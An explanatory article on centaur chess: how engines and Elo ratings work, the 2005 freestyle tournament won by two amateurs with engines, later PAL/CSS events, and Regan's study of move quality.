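# Centaur chess and human collaboration with superhuman game engines

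## How engines, ratings and human–engine teams work

In centaur chess, people and computer programs play as one side, and a person decides each move. Garry Kasparov, then the world's highest-rated player, launched it as a public event in 1998, a year after losing a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue. In the online tournaments of 2005 to 2008, such teams, known as centaurs, usually finished ahead of programs playing alone, but their advantage shrank as the programs improved. In the board game Go, programs overtook the best people only in 2016 and 2017, and professionals' unaided moves got better after AlphaGo, the first of those programs, appeared.

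Centaur tournaments test whether a person can improve a machine's decisions, while the Go record is evidence on whether a machine can improve a person's. People often treat these as one question. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of how the programs work and how players and researchers measure strength.

### How an engine chooses a move

A chess engine is a program that takes a position and returns a move or a ranked list of moves with scores. Its search function builds a tree of possible continuations, starting with the moves available now, then the opponent's replies, then the replies to those. Its evaluation function scores the position at the end of each branch. Scores are usually measured in pawns, so +1.00 means White has an advantage worth roughly one extra pawn. In a procedure called minimax, the engine then carries the scores back up the tree, assuming that both sides play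 their best. At each position, it keeps the highest score among the branches if White is to move and the lowest if Black is to move.

The tree grows quickly. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, two moves by each side lead to 30⁴, or 810,000, end positions. Many engines therefore use a shortcut called alpha–beta search. Suppose the engine has found that one move keeps White at +0.30, and then finds that another move allows a Black reply leading to −1.00. It can skip Black's remaining replies to that second move, because Black already has a way to hold White below +0.30. The engine still chooses the same move as it would with a full search. If it examines the best move first at every point, it needs to evaluate only 1,799 of the 810,000 end positions.

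Programmers used to write the evaluation function by hand, with terms for factors such as material, pawn structure and king safety. Stockfish, a free engine maintained by volunteers, added a neural network in 2020 and dropped the handwritten rules in 2023. AlphaZero, which the company DeepMind introduced in 2017, uses a different design. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (Ciancarini and Pareschi, 2026) describes it as a learned network combined with an explicit search. The network picks out promising moves and estimates who is winning, and the search concentrates on those moves. Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a volunteer project with the same design.

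In either design, the engine estimates the value of the position at the end of a branch. If a move's refutation lies beyond the point where the search stops, only a good evaluation function can compensate. Early centaur players hoped to help here, with long-term plans whose benefits lay too deep for the search.

Engines also use prepared data at the start and end of a game. An opening book is a file of opening moves, which may run to 20 moves or more in deeply analysed lines. People often choose what goes into it, so an "engine alone", meaning one that plays without human choice during the game, may still follow choices people made beforehand. An endgame tablebase gives the true result (win, draw or loss) of every position with few enough pieces on the board, at present seven including the kings. Because its makers compute these results by working backwards from checkmate, a person can add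 nothing once a game reaches a position in the tablebase.

### Ratings

Chess players measure strength with Elo ratings, after the physicist Arpad Elo. The gap between two ratings gives the expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

The gap is the opponent's rating minus the player's own. For a player rated 40 points below the opponent, 10^(40/400) is about 1.259, so the player's expected score is 1/(1 + 1.259), or 0.443, and the opponent's is 0.557. At a gap of 400 points, the weaker player's expected score is 1/(1 + 10), or 0.091, which is one point in eleven games.

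A new version of Stockfish, the top engine, is roughly 40 rating points stronger than the last. Its developers measured a gain of up to 44 points for version 19, released in September 2026, over version 18. Version 18 had gained up to 46 over version 17.

Different mixes of wins, draws and losses can produce the same expected score. A player can score 55.5 points out of 100 with 12 wins, 87 draws and one loss, or with 55 wins, one draw and 44 losses. The mix matters for strong engines and centaurs, which draw a great many games. Small rating gaps take many games to detect. A player rated 40 points above an opponent has an expected score of 0.557. For that score to be two standard errors above an even score, the player needs about 300 games if none are drawn, or about 100 if two-thirds are, so a ten-round tournament cannot settle whether one entrant is 40 points better than another.

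The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction. Ratings are therefore comparable only among players connected by a network of games. The international chess federation, FIDE, rates people by their games against other people, while separate groups of testers rate engines by their games against other engines. Very few serious games now link the two pools.

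### Engine strength from 1997 to 2026

Kasparov beat Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and lost the rematch in May 1997 by 3½–2½. Deep Blue was a special-purpose machine that searched about 200 million positions a second. Programs on ordinary computers took some years to catch up. Vladimir Kramnik, Kasparov's successor as world champion, drew a match with one of them, Deep Fritz, in 2002, and Kasparov drew two such matches in 2003.

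Engines then overtook the best human players within about two years. In June 2005 Hydra, a machine with 64 processors, beat Michael Adams, the world's seventh-ranked player, 5½–½. That November the former FIDE champion Ruslan Ponomariov defeated the program Fritz in Bilbao, the last known win by a person against a leading engine under normal tournament conditions. At the end of 2006 Deep Fritz beat Kramnik 4–2 on a computer with two standard Intel processors, searching eight million positions a second, a twenty-fifth of Deep Blue's speed. In 2009 a program on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw while searching fewer than 20,000 positions a second. Better evaluation and more selective search had replaced most of the brute force. The centaur successes of 2005 to 2008 thus came as engines were overtaking the best players, when the two were still close enough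 in strength for each to contribute.

The best human players and the best engines are no longer close in strength. ChessBase's *FIDE ratings* (2026) lists Magnus Carlsen as the top-rated human in December 2026, at 2804, with Fabiano Caruana and Hikaru Nakamura 12 points behind. CCRL, a group of volunteer testers, rated Stockfish at about 3650 in November 2026, in games with 15 minutes for every 40 moves. With a gap of about 846 points, the Elo formula implies that Carlsen would be expected to score less than one point in a hundred games against Stockfish.

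That figure is only a rough guide, because of the separate pools. Even among engines, a rating depends on the list. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, both for variants that shuffle the pieces' starting squares. The ratings differ by 264 points, although each is based on more than 5,800 games and has a margin of error below ten points.

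Handicap games avoid the problem, since they pit people against engines directly. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes versions of the engine that begin the game with a piece missing. Versions without a rook beat grandmasters by wide margins in rapid games. In blitz, where each side has only a few minutes, a person must be nearly as strong as an International Master, the title below grandmaster, to break even against a version without its queen. People do better with more time to think, so these results would not carry over unchanged to a slow game, but a rook is too large a handicap to give an opponent of nearly equal strength.

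### Three ways to play with an engine

The idea of pairing people with chess programs predates strong programs. The British computer scientist Donald Michie suggested "consultation chess" between man and machine in 1972. The idea became a spectator event in June 1998 in León, Spain, when Kasparov played six games against Veselin Topalov in a format he named advanced chess. Each player had a computer running the engine Fritz 5 and one hour per game. They agreed to consult a database of past games only in the third and fourth games. The match ended 3–3.

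In advanced chess, the player typically forms a plan, checks candidate moves for blunders with the engine, and chooses among the moves that pass. If the engine rates two moves as equal, the player decides between them. León continued to hold advanced chess events, and Viswanathan Anand won three in a row from 1999 to 2001 before losing to Kramnik in 2002. Both sides had the same help and no engine played alone, so these matches cannot show whether the players improved on the engines.

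Freestyle chess removed most of the restrictions. Players compete over the internet, usually from home, and may use any engines, databases and human helpers within the time limit. After a first blitz event in 2004, a sponsored series ran from 2005 to 2008 with prizes totalling 132,000 euros. Two amateurs won its opening tournament. Ciancarini and Pareschi distinguish advanced chess, in which one player uses an engine to extend their own analysis, from freestyle, in which a team may coordinate several engines and several people. Skill at running the machines can then count for as much as skill at chess. Freestyle events also admitted engines without human partners, so their results are far more informative than León's about what the person adds.

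In correspondence chess, players send each other moves over months or years. The main correspondence federation permits engines, so nearly every serious game is between centaurs. A player can leave an engine running on one position for days, or explore a side line by hand and return to the engine with a new question. If human judgement needs time to find an engine's mistakes, correspondence chess provides that time.

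### Augmentation and synergy

"The team did better" can mean two things, depending on the comparison. Let P be performance on some common measure, H the person, A the engine, and H+A the two together. Following earlier work by Vaccaro and colleagues, Ciancarini and Pareschi define

augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

Augmentation is the team's gain over the person alone, and synergy is its gain over whichever member is better alone. Suppose that, on a single rating scale, a grandmaster is rated 2800, an engine 3600 and the two together 3560. Augmentation is then 3560 − 2800 = +760 points, while synergy is 3560 − 3600 = −40. The engine would score about 56 points in 100 games against the team, so anyone who cared only about winning would use the engine alone.

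The loss comes from overrides, the decisions in which the person rejects the engine's first choice. Let q be the share of overrides that improve on that choice, g the average gain when they do, and l the average loss when they do not. Overriding pays only if

q × g > (1 − q) × l

When gains and losses are of similar size, the person has to be right in more than half of all disagreements with the engine. This requires skill at recognising positions in which the engine has gone wrong, not just skill at chess. As engines improve, those positions become rarer, but the person can still spoil a good move. Ciancarini and Pareschi call human intervention under such conditions an "asymmetric error channel". A person may still help without overriding the engine, for instance by preparing the openings, choosing which engine to run or deciding where it should spend its time.

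In a 2024 meta-analysis of experiments in many fields outside chess, Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI help did better on average than people without it, which is called augmentation. They did not find synergy, meaning that the combination did no better on average than the better of the two alone. Chess research has seldom tested for synergy. Of the 84 studies from 2023 to 2026 that Ciancarini and Pareschi classified, only seven evaluated it.

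Learning should be measured separately from synergy. When a Go professional studies with a program and later plays without it, the program takes no part in the decisions, so the relevant measure is the change in the person's performance from before the study to after it. This measure has no machine-alone equivalent, so a large gain in learning is compatible with any value of synergy, including a strongly negative one.

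### Grading moves with an engine

Game results are a coarse measure. A tournament may yield ten results per player, but each game contains dozens of decisions. Researchers therefore often run a strong engine over the recorded games and compare each move with the move the engine rates best. They use three main measures.

The move-match rate is the share of moves that coincide with the engine's first choice. It is simple but ignores the size of an error, so a move that is 0.01 pawns worse than the best counts the same as one that loses the queen. Average error takes size into account. If the engine rates the best move at +0.50 and the move in the game at +0.20, the player has lost 0.30 pawns, or 30 centipawns, and the grader averages such losses over the game. But a pawn does not always matter equally. Dropping from 0 to −1 may lose the game, while dropping from +9 to +8 does not change who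 will win. Win-rate loss deals with this by first converting evaluations into chances of winning, so a move that lowers the player's chances from 62% to 58% counts as a loss of four percentage points. It is the natural measure in Go, where modern programs already evaluate positions as winning chances.

All three treat the grading engine's evaluations as correct, which favours anyone who used a similar engine. In the extreme case, the grader is the same engine that the centaur consulted, at the same settings. An engine that always plays its first choice then has a match rate of 100% and an average error of zero by construction. The centaur can at best equal those scores, so measured synergy can never be positive. Every override counts as a mistake, even a brilliant one that exposed a flaw in the engine.

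Grading with a later, much stronger engine reduces the bias, because it can detect some of the older engine's mistakes. Using an engine from a different family should also help, though less than one might expect. The developers of Stockfish 19 trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions rescored with a Leela network. Two engines with different names and search methods may therefore share errors, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between independently trained engines.

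The same difficulty affects studies of learning. A player who has memorised an engine's opening moves will match that engine for the first 15 moves without having understood any of them. Excluding the opening removes the crudest form of this problem, but a player may also have learned which moves an engine tends to choose in quiet positions where several are equally good. That would raise the match rate without necessarily improving the player's results. Average error and win-rate loss are safer measures here because neither penalises a choice between equally good moves.

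Move grades and game results can differ even without such bias. ChessDS's *XPAR Rankings* (2026) convert move-by-move analysis into a number on an Elo-like scale. In November 2026 the Belarusian grandmaster Denis Lazavik was eighth on that list at 2857, although his ordinary rating was 2636. Caruana was ninth at 2833, with an ordinary rating of 2784. Lazavik may be much stronger than his results so far suggest, or he may reach positions where good moves are easier to find. Move grades alone cannot show which explanation is right. The same uncertainty applies to a centaur that steers for quiet positions and makes few errors in them.

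## The 2005 freestyle tournament won by two amateurs

The first tournament in the sponsored freestyle series ran on the internet chess server Playchess from 28 May to 19 June 2005. Players call it the first PAL/CSS event, after the PAL Group of Abu Dhabi, which paid for it, and the German magazine *Computerschach & Spiele*. PAL was also developing Hydra, the machine that beat Michael Adams later that June, and entered two versions of it in the tournament. First prize was $10,000.

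Players without a chess title had to start in a qualifier. ChessBase's *Eleven qualify for main freestyle tournament* reports 48 entries from twenty countries. They played seven rounds under the Swiss system, which pairs entrants with similar scores and eliminates nobody. The top eleven joined grandmasters, International Masters and invited computer teams in the main event, which had a field of 43.

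In the main event, each side had 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move. After eight rounds, the top four entries went straight to the quarter-finals. Five others, tied on 5 points, played off for the remaining four places at 15 minutes plus 5 seconds a move. Each knockout match had four games at 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move, with faster games to break a 2–2 tie. ZackS came first in both Swiss stages, each time by a full point, and then won all three of its knockout matches.

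| Stage | Date (2005) | Games | ZackS's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualifier | from 28 May | 7 | 6 points, first of 48 |
| Main event | 3–5 June | 8 | 6½ points, first of 43 |
| Quarter-final | 12 June | up to 4, plus tie-breaks | beat International Master Jörg Blauert ("Rentner2") |
| Semi-final | 18 June | up to 4, plus tie-breaks | beat grandmaster Vladimir Kosyrev ("Tank1") |
| Final | 19 June | 4 | beat grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov's team 2½–1½ |

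In some teams the people did very little. Peter Feldtmann, who finished 43rd in the qualifier, chose the openings but seldom interfered with the engine after that, and complained that the event seemed to be purely an engine tournament. The team Mendheim had eight computers and wasted so much time entering moves on them that one member thought a single engine left running would have done better. Eros Riccio, an Italian correspondence player, was at work during the first round, so he told his father, a weak player, to copy the moves of the engine Shredder 9, and his father won. Riccio's entry took all four points on the first day. On the second, with Riccio away, Shredder 9 played by itself and scored one point out of three, from a loss and two quick draws.

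### Hydra's elimination

Neither version of Hydra reached the quarter-finals. The 16-processor version, Hydra Chimera, scored 3½ out of 8 and came 24th. The 32-processor version, Hydra Scylla, scored 4 and came 16th, a point short of the play-off. The Hydra team said in an interview in ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) that Chimera had played without human involvement, while people had intervened in Scylla's games. The team had also installed a new version of Scylla two days before the start, without testing it fully, and blamed this for some of its trouble.

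One unattended machine, a four-processor server called Dieb Fritz that ran commercial engines, advanced after scoring 5 points and surviving the play-off. Kosyrev then knocked it out using a less powerful computer. ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament* (2005) includes a game in which Kosyrev left the machine with a bad bishop, hemmed in by its own pawns, and won the ending more than twenty moves later. The commentator doubted that any computer could have planned this.

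ZackS stayed anonymous until the tournament ended, when ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005) identified the team as Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New Hampshire with United States ratings of 1685 and about 1390. Kosyrev was rated 2542, 857 points above Cramton. If the American and international scales roughly agree, Cramton would be expected to score less than one point in a hundred games against Kosyrev without computers. Dobrov, who lost the final, had worked with a colleague rated above 2600. Many spectators suspected that Kasparov was secretly helping the amateurs. Kasparov denied it and added that the rules would have allowed it.

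### How Cramton and Stephen chose their moves

Their method is known from their own account in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), given three days after the final. They used three ordinary computers, two of which held endgame tablebases. A 2.8 GHz Dell usually ran the engine Shredder 8, an AMD machine ran Fritz 8 or Junior 7, and an older 1.6 GHz Dell ran Junior 7. On rare occasions they also consulted a fourth engine, Gambit Tiger. The amateurs did not win by having better machines, since several of their rivals had the newer Shredder 9 and Dieb Fritz could search five million positions a second.

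For each difficult move, the two amateurs listed candidates, usually three or fewer. These came from their experience of similar positions or were moves the engines agreed on. Each partner then analysed different lines. When one found a strong continuation, they examined it together and compared the engines' evaluations, mainly those of Shredder and Fritz.

Comparing engines is useful only to someone who knows how they differ. Stephen had played more than 10,000 engine games on Playchess, and the pair said one of their main strengths was knowing how each engine evaluated particular kinds of position. They also claimed they could get past the horizon effect, the errors an engine makes because its search stops too soon. The usual way is to play out a line on the board and restart the engine from the later position. A person who picks the right line can thus have the engine search it much more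 deeply than it would have on its own.

They did much of the work before the games. They played openings from their own repertoires, checked them against database statistics and tried out ideas in engine games. They also prepared for particular opponents, and the quarter-final showed how much they depended on this. They expected to face the grandmaster Sergey Volkov and learned only minutes before the match that their opponent was Blauert, who they knew handled one line against their Sicilian Defence very well. He played that line in the second game. They could not work out the complications in time, chose a poor bishop move and, by their own account, probably had a losing position at one point. They switched to another defence for the fourth game and won.

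### The third game of the final

Preparation and the clock both mattered in the game that decided the final. In the first game Dobrov surprised them with the Najdorf, a variation of the Sicilian that he rarely played according to their database, and they managed only a draw. They had White again in the third game and switched to the Sozin, a different system against the Najdorf. Stephen had tested it in hundreds of engine games. They even changed their usual seventh move because they expected Dobrov to answer the alternative with the standard 7...b5, the focus of most of the testing, and he did.

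Their preparation lasted until move 17 and included a pawn advance, 16.f6, that Stephen had found in a correspondence game months earlier. By then the 15-second increments had left them with two minutes more than they started with, while Dobrov was down to about 54 minutes. He had begun to take two or three minutes a move, so they concluded that he was not fully prepared for the line. They spent their extra time testing plans in the middlegame, and by move 24 Dobrov had caught up on the clock.

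At move 23, with ZackS a pawn ahead, almost every engine ranked the quiet pawn move 23.h3 first. The two amateurs considered it for some time but played 23.Qe3. They reasoned that Black's only sensible plan was to advance his central pawns, and that with the white queen on e3 he would first have to move his own queen to a worse square. Dobrov moved his queen, and ZackS then played h3. Overriding the engines therefore changed the order of their moves more than their plan. In the quarter-final, they had also played a rook move that the spectators' engines had not predicted, then made the predicted move three turns later.

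It is unclear whether 23.Qe3 was better than 23.h3. The winners published no evaluations of the two moves, and 23.h3 might also have won. A few moves later they opened the queenside, although Fritz 8 rated Black slightly better. They admitted afterwards that they had not been sure of the merits of this during the game. By move 34 almost any engine showed a forced win for White, and Dobrov resigned on move 58. He then had to win the fourth game to stay in the match, but ZackS reached a slightly better position. Dobrov offered a draw, which gave ZackS the title.

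### Kasparov's claim about process

The result became famous largely through Kasparov's 2010 essay in the *New York Review of Books*. He credited the amateurs' skill at "coaching" their computers to look deeply into positions. He concluded more generally that a weak human with a machine and a better process was superior to a strong computer alone and, more remarkably, to a strong human with a machine and an inferior process. The tournament provides better evidence for the comparison with computers alone than for the comparison with strong humans using machines.

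ZackS finished three points ahead of Chimera, the unattended Hydra, and a point and a half ahead of Dieb Fritz. At a 40% draw rate, a three-point gap over eight games is about two standard errors. Arno Nickel, a correspondence grandmaster who played in the event and drew with Hydra in 102 moves, observed in ChessBase's *GM Arno Nickel* (2005) that all the leading programs had got into trouble without human advice. He suggested that this would probably not have happened in 15-minute games. He misjudged Hydra in the same interview, where he thought Adams might draw their match or even win it.

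That match gives some idea of how well the freestyle teams played. ChessBase's *Adams vs Hydra* (2005) records that Adams played the 32-processor Hydra, the same hardware that had scored only 50% in the freestyle event a few weeks earlier. By the Elo formula, Hydra's score of 5½ out of 6 implies a gap of about 416 points. If the machine played equally well in both events, its typical freestyle opponent was about 400 points stronger than Adams, then seventh in the world. Six games give only a very rough estimate, and the untested software may have weakened Hydra in the first event, but 50% was still a respectable score against this field.

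Adding a person to a very strong machine did not bring success by itself. Scylla had human help and twice as many processors as Chimera but scored only half a point more, perhaps because of the new software or because the people intervened badly. Six of the eight quarter-final entries were titled players with computers, and ChessBase concluded that this combination was much stronger in general than superior hardware alone. But about three-quarters of the main-event field had entered directly, as titled players or invited computer teams, so titled players may have been nearly as common in the field as in the quarter-finals.

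Later accounts often describe the amateurs as having beaten Hydra itself. In an excerpt from *Smarter Than You Think*, printed in ChessBase's *How technology is changing our minds* (2013), Clive Thompson writes that they "trounced" a version of Hydra that played entirely by itself. A reader commenting on Princeton CITP's *Chess Computer Crushes Elite Human Player* wrote that "chess nobodies" had "creamed" Hydra. The two sides could have met only in the main event, because the Hydras skipped the qualifier and did not reach the knockout. Neither ChessBase's report on the main event nor the winners' own account mentions such a game. ZackS did finish well ahead of both machines in the same tournament. Kasparov also wrote that Hydra was no match for a strong player with a relatively weak laptop. The closest published game is Kosyrev's win with a lesser computer, but that was against Dieb Fritz,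 not Hydra.

### Was ZackS the best team?

The comparison with strong players and their machines is based on few games. ZackS played roughly 27, and a single win decided the final. The best team often fails to win a short knockout tournament. Suppose one of eight quarter-finalists is 50 rating points stronger than each of the others, 60% of games are drawn, and a coin toss settles each tied match. The strongest team then wins a four-game match about 67% of the time, and three in a row only 0.67³, or 30%, of the time. With a 100-point advantage, it would still win the title only about 55% of the time.

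Luck alone is unlikely to explain ZackS's results across the two Swiss stages. If all 43 entries in the main event had been equally strong, with 40% of games drawn, each would have had about a 1 in 55 chance of reaching 6½ points, and at least one would have done so about half the time. The score would therefore be weak evidence of skill if ZackS had attracted attention only afterwards, but the team had already won the qualifier. ZackS also reached the final of the fifth event in the series, according to Nickel's *Freestyle Chess*.

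In the main event, ZackS finished one point ahead of the teams of grandmasters Dobrov, Kosyrev and Konstantin Landa. The standard error of the difference between two eight-game scores is about a point and a half, so the scores do not reliably distinguish the four teams. Stephen called the first two rounds "very lucky". The results support the view that ZackS was about as good as the best grandmaster teams, but do not show that it was better. Matching them was still remarkable for two players rated some 850 to 1,150 points below Kosyrev.

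No one documented how the grandmasters worked, either. Kasparov inferred from their loss that their process was inferior, which makes his explanation hard to test. Besides their procedure for choosing moves, the amateurs had Stephen's experience of 10,000 engine games and opening analysis that had taken months to build up. A newcomer who copied their routine of listing candidate moves and comparing engines would have had neither. The amateurs were weak players without engines, but they may have been among the strongest entrants at judging when an engine was wrong.

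No entry ran Shredder 8 and Fritz 8 on the same three computers, with the same openings and no human choosing the moves, so the tournament results can't be used to measure how much that judgement added.

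## Freestyle results and measured move quality, 2005 to 2008

The PAL Group paid for seven more freestyle tournaments after the one that ZackS won. Most had a Swiss qualifier, followed by a final in which eight or ten entries played one another. Engines playing alone did well in several qualifiers, but a person or team using engines won each of the eight events. The second winner's status needs some explaining.

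| Event | Date | Winner | Type of entry | Best known result of an engine alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May–June 2005 | ZackS | Centaur, two amateurs | Quarter-final (Dieb Fritz) |
| 2 | March–April 2006 | Zorchamp | Centaur, one person with Hydra | First in the qualifier (Vvarkey) |
| 3 | June–July 2006 | Rajlich | Centaur, team with a grandmaster | Three reached the tie-breaks, none the final |
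| 4 | Sept.–Oct. 2006 | Xakru | Centaur, team | Unclear |
| 5 | March 2007 | Flying Saucers | Centaur, one person | Two qualified, then switched to centaur play |
| 6 | June 2007 | Rajlich | Centaur, team with two International Masters | First in the qualifier, sixth in the final (Mission Control) |
| 7 | Sept. 2007 | Ibermax | Centaur, team | Unknown |
| 8 | April 2008 | Ultima | Centaur, probably one person | Unknown |

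The last column has gaps because reports seldom identified every entry that ran without a person. In the fourth event, ChessBase called one finalist, Elissa, an "engine player". Elissa was Stephen of ZackS under another name, and the phrase may only mean that he relied heavily on his engine. From the seventh event on, the organisers made entrants enter every move by hand, but they could still enter the engine's first choice each time.

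*Freestyle* (Nickel, 2008) compares the first seven champions. Five were teams, and only three included an International Master or a grandmaster. All seven had strong hardware, good opening books and advanced knowledge of engines, but they also needed some luck. Ultima, whom ChessBase took to be the correspondence player Eros Riccio, qualified for the eighth final in tenth and last place, half a tie-break point ahead of two others with the same score.

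### Was Zorchamp a centaur?

The claim that centaurs always won depends on whether Zorchamp, which won the second event with Hydra, was a centaur. The Hydra team told ChessBase that in 2005 Zor_Champ was the 16-processor Hydra playing with no human involvement. One game database still lists *Zor Champ (Computer)*.

By 2006, however, the name Zorchamp evidently belonged to a person who played with Hydra. The Chess Programming Wiki identifies Zorchamp as Hydra's sponsor, a chess lover who played in freestyle events with it. In a report on the third event, Nickel mentioned Zorchamp's private website and listed "Zorchamp (with Hydra)" beside a grandmaster "with Hiarcs", another engine. In his list of champions, he also credited Zorchamp with experience of correspondence chess. The best evidence is from June 2007, when Nickel (2007) wondered in *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament*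 whether an engine-only player would become champion for the first time, so he probably did not regard the 2006 champion as an engine alone.

Zorchamp's title therefore counts as a centaur win, but nobody published how often he overrode Hydra, if he ever did. In the fourth event, Zorchamp had a winning position but shuffled pieces aimlessly before finding the winning idea on move 100. Engines without a plan often play like this, although ChessBase suggested that time trouble may have been the reason. The title is weak evidence that a person's choices improved on those of a very strong machine.

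### Engines alone in the qualifiers

Engines playing alone had their best results in the second event. One of them, Vvarkey, ran on a high-end computer and won the qualifier with 7½ points out of 8, and four of the eight finalists were engines alone. Games in the final were fast, at 45 minutes plus 5 seconds a move. For the third event, the organisers went back to 60 minutes plus 15 seconds a move to give people more time for analysis.

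About 30 of the more than 100 entries in that event ran automatically, mostly with versions of Rybka, a new engine by the International Master Vasik Rajlich. None of them reached the final. If automatic entries had been as likely to qualify as the others, the eight-player final would have had none of them only about 6% of the time (0.7⁸). That fits the idea that people need time to be useful, but it is hardly conclusive. Nickel himself thought the tie-breaks could just as easily have gone the other way.

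Rajlich's team won the final with 5 points out of 7. At least two of the eight finalists had machines with eight processor cores, but *Rajlich Team won the third Freestyle tournament* (Nickel, 2006) credited the decisive games to people's positional ideas rather than hardware. People also lost games that engines would not have lost. The Dutch player Campolungo twice released the mouse on the wrong square, once turning an equal position into a lost one.

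The sixth event, held a year later at the same time limit, had 112 entries. About half ran automatically, and these took five of the ten places in the final, so having a person choose the moves no longer brought a visible advantage in qualifying. The two groups overlapped somewhat. Nick Carlin's team Flyingfatman, listed as engine-only, switched to centaur play for its last three games. The International Master Dennis Breder, listed as a centaur, had time to play only two games as one.

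### The 32-processor Rybka

Mission Control, a copy of Rybka running on 32 processors, won that qualifier with five wins and three draws. Its operator, Sujay Jagannathan, let it play by itself. It searched about 21 plies (moves by one side) deep on average. Nickel played it in the fifth round and could not tell whether he was facing an engine or a centaur.

In the first round of the final, three weeks later, Carlin's team led Mission Control into the Poisoned Pawn, a heavily analysed line of the Sicilian Defence in which Black takes a pawn with the queen and comes under attack. At move 21 White castled, a fairly new idea that took the engine out of its opening book, but Mission Control kept playing quickly. Three moves later, after a short analysis with their own engine, Carlin's team found a bishop move that prepared a rook sacrifice.

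The attack worked only because White could capture a knight with the queen at move 30 and let Black take a rook in return. Nickel (2007), in *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament*, explains that this capture was beyond Mission Control's search horizon when it had to defend. The machine spent 11 minutes on its last move, then detected what was coming and resigned after 26 moves. Carlin's team had a less powerful computer but could direct it to analyse the right line.

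Mission Control finished sixth with one win, two losses and six draws. One of its losses was to PvP, which had qualified as an engine playing alone. Mission Control ended two points behind Rajlich's team, a gap of about one and a half standard errors over nine games with 62% draws, so its sixth place alone is weak evidence of how strong it was.

The games between centaurs and engines are a slightly better test. Breder again played as a centaur in only two games, against Rajlich and Mission Control. If the other three engine-only qualifiers still played without a human choosing moves, centaurs scored 15 points in 25 games against engines. That score corresponds to a rating advantage of about 70 points, but it too is only about one and a half standard errors from an even score.

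Centaurs may have done better in finals because they could prepare for known opponents, and an engine that always follows the same opening book is easy to prepare for. In the fifth event, both engine-only qualifiers switched to centaur play for the final, and Nickel concluded that they did not trust an automatic Rybka against opponents with special preparation. One of the qualifiers, Jagannathan, who played as Hercules01, came last and blamed two endgame bugs, a disconnection, and an error in the opening book. Some of the engines' losses therefore had more to do with unreliable software than with chess judgement.

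### How Dagh Nielsen won the fifth event

Dagh Nielsen, the winner of the fifth event, described his methods in detail. He was a 30-year-old Danish mathematician with an international rating of 2163, well below master level, and played alone under the name Flying Saucers. He won four games and drew five in the final, finishing half a point ahead of the field.

Nielsen ran two copies of Rybka. The first, on a four-core computer that Rajlich lent him, looked only for the best move, so it could search as deeply as possible. The second, on his own two-core machine, showed the best two, three or four moves with their scores. He could move on if one move scored far above the others, because the position was forced, and if several were close he knew which alternatives to check.

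Unlike ZackS, he consulted only one engine. In his report, which Nickel published, he argued that a centaur gains most from knowing which lines its engine neglects and which positions it misjudges. He doubted that a second engine would add much once a player had learned to correct for these faults.

Nielsen's notes to five of his games show how he used this knowledge. His first qualifying game seemed headed for a draw by perpetual check. He knew that Rybka had trouble assessing pawn endings well before they arose, so he looked for a way to reach one. He found a rook check, several moves ahead, that forced the exchange of queens and rooks and left a winning pawn ending. None of the engines he tested recognised the strength of the check within a reasonable time. The win also depended on a mistake by his opponent, who chose the wrong way to force the draw.

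Rybka also tended to overrate the advance of the h-pawn against a castled king. ZackS made such an advance in the eighth round of the final. Nielsen had checked the idea a few moves earlier and decided that he had nothing to fear, so he countered in the centre and won in 70 moves. He suspected that his opponents had relied too heavily on Rybka's favourable evaluation, which he had distrusted.

Nielsen also took his opponents' clocks into account. In the fifth round, he was attacking the Ukrainian grandmaster Yuri Solodovnichenko, who had seven or eight minutes left. Nielsen quietly pushed his a-pawn, a move he thought no engine was likely to suggest. He was almost sure that Solodovnichenko would respond with a certain capture, which he had already analysed to a win, and Solodovnichenko did. An engine that assumes the best reply from both sides would not choose a move for this reason.

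Much of the work came before the tournament. In the first round, Nielsen used a new king move that he had studied for months, then gave up a rook for a bishop. His opponents, the Italian team Rodo, at first wondered whether he had slipped with the mouse. They spent 20 minutes on one reply and had about 25 left, while he still had his full hour. His preparation lasted until move 34, and they resigned after move 37.

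Nielsen chose these examples himself to illustrate the "human touch", so they cannot show how often his overrides succeeded. An engine alone could also have played the rook sacrifice if someone had put it in the opening book. Nielsen wrote that he did not know whether a pure engine would have done worse from the critical position even in his win against ZackS.

### Regan's comparison of move quality

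Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, compared freestyle entries and engines by the quality of their moves instead of their results. His *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013) contains 850 data points from the eight PAL/CSS events. Each data point covers one entrant's performance over at least 100 moves.

For comparison, Regan assembled almost the same number of performances by engines alone from the same years. Half came from international computer championships and half from matches run by CEGT, a group of engine testers. Regan split the CEGT matches into segments of ten games.

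The grader was Stockfish 4, released in August 2013. It searched each position to a depth of 19 plies, rarely taking more than 20 seconds, and cleared its memory before every search so that others could reproduce the results. Although the players had often spent far longer on their moves, Regan argued that a quick grader can still be used to compare overall quality, just as someone can use a net to compare the density of particles in two lakes even if most particles slip through.

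Regan ranked all the performances together in three ways. In the ranking by move-match rate, the share of moves that agreed with Stockfish's first choice, freestyle entries took 8 of the top 10 places, 42 of the top 50 and 85 of the top 100. Two equally good groups would each have taken about half. In the ranking by average error, freestyle entries took slightly less than half of the top places.

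The third ranking used scaled average error. Players give up more centipawns when one side is already ahead, even by half a pawn, and engines do so almost as much as people. A player two pawns ahead may accept a slightly lower evaluation for a simpler win. Regan therefore gave less weight to centipawns lost in unbalanced positions, and left out positions where either side led by more than three pawns. Freestyle entries fell just short of half on this measure too.

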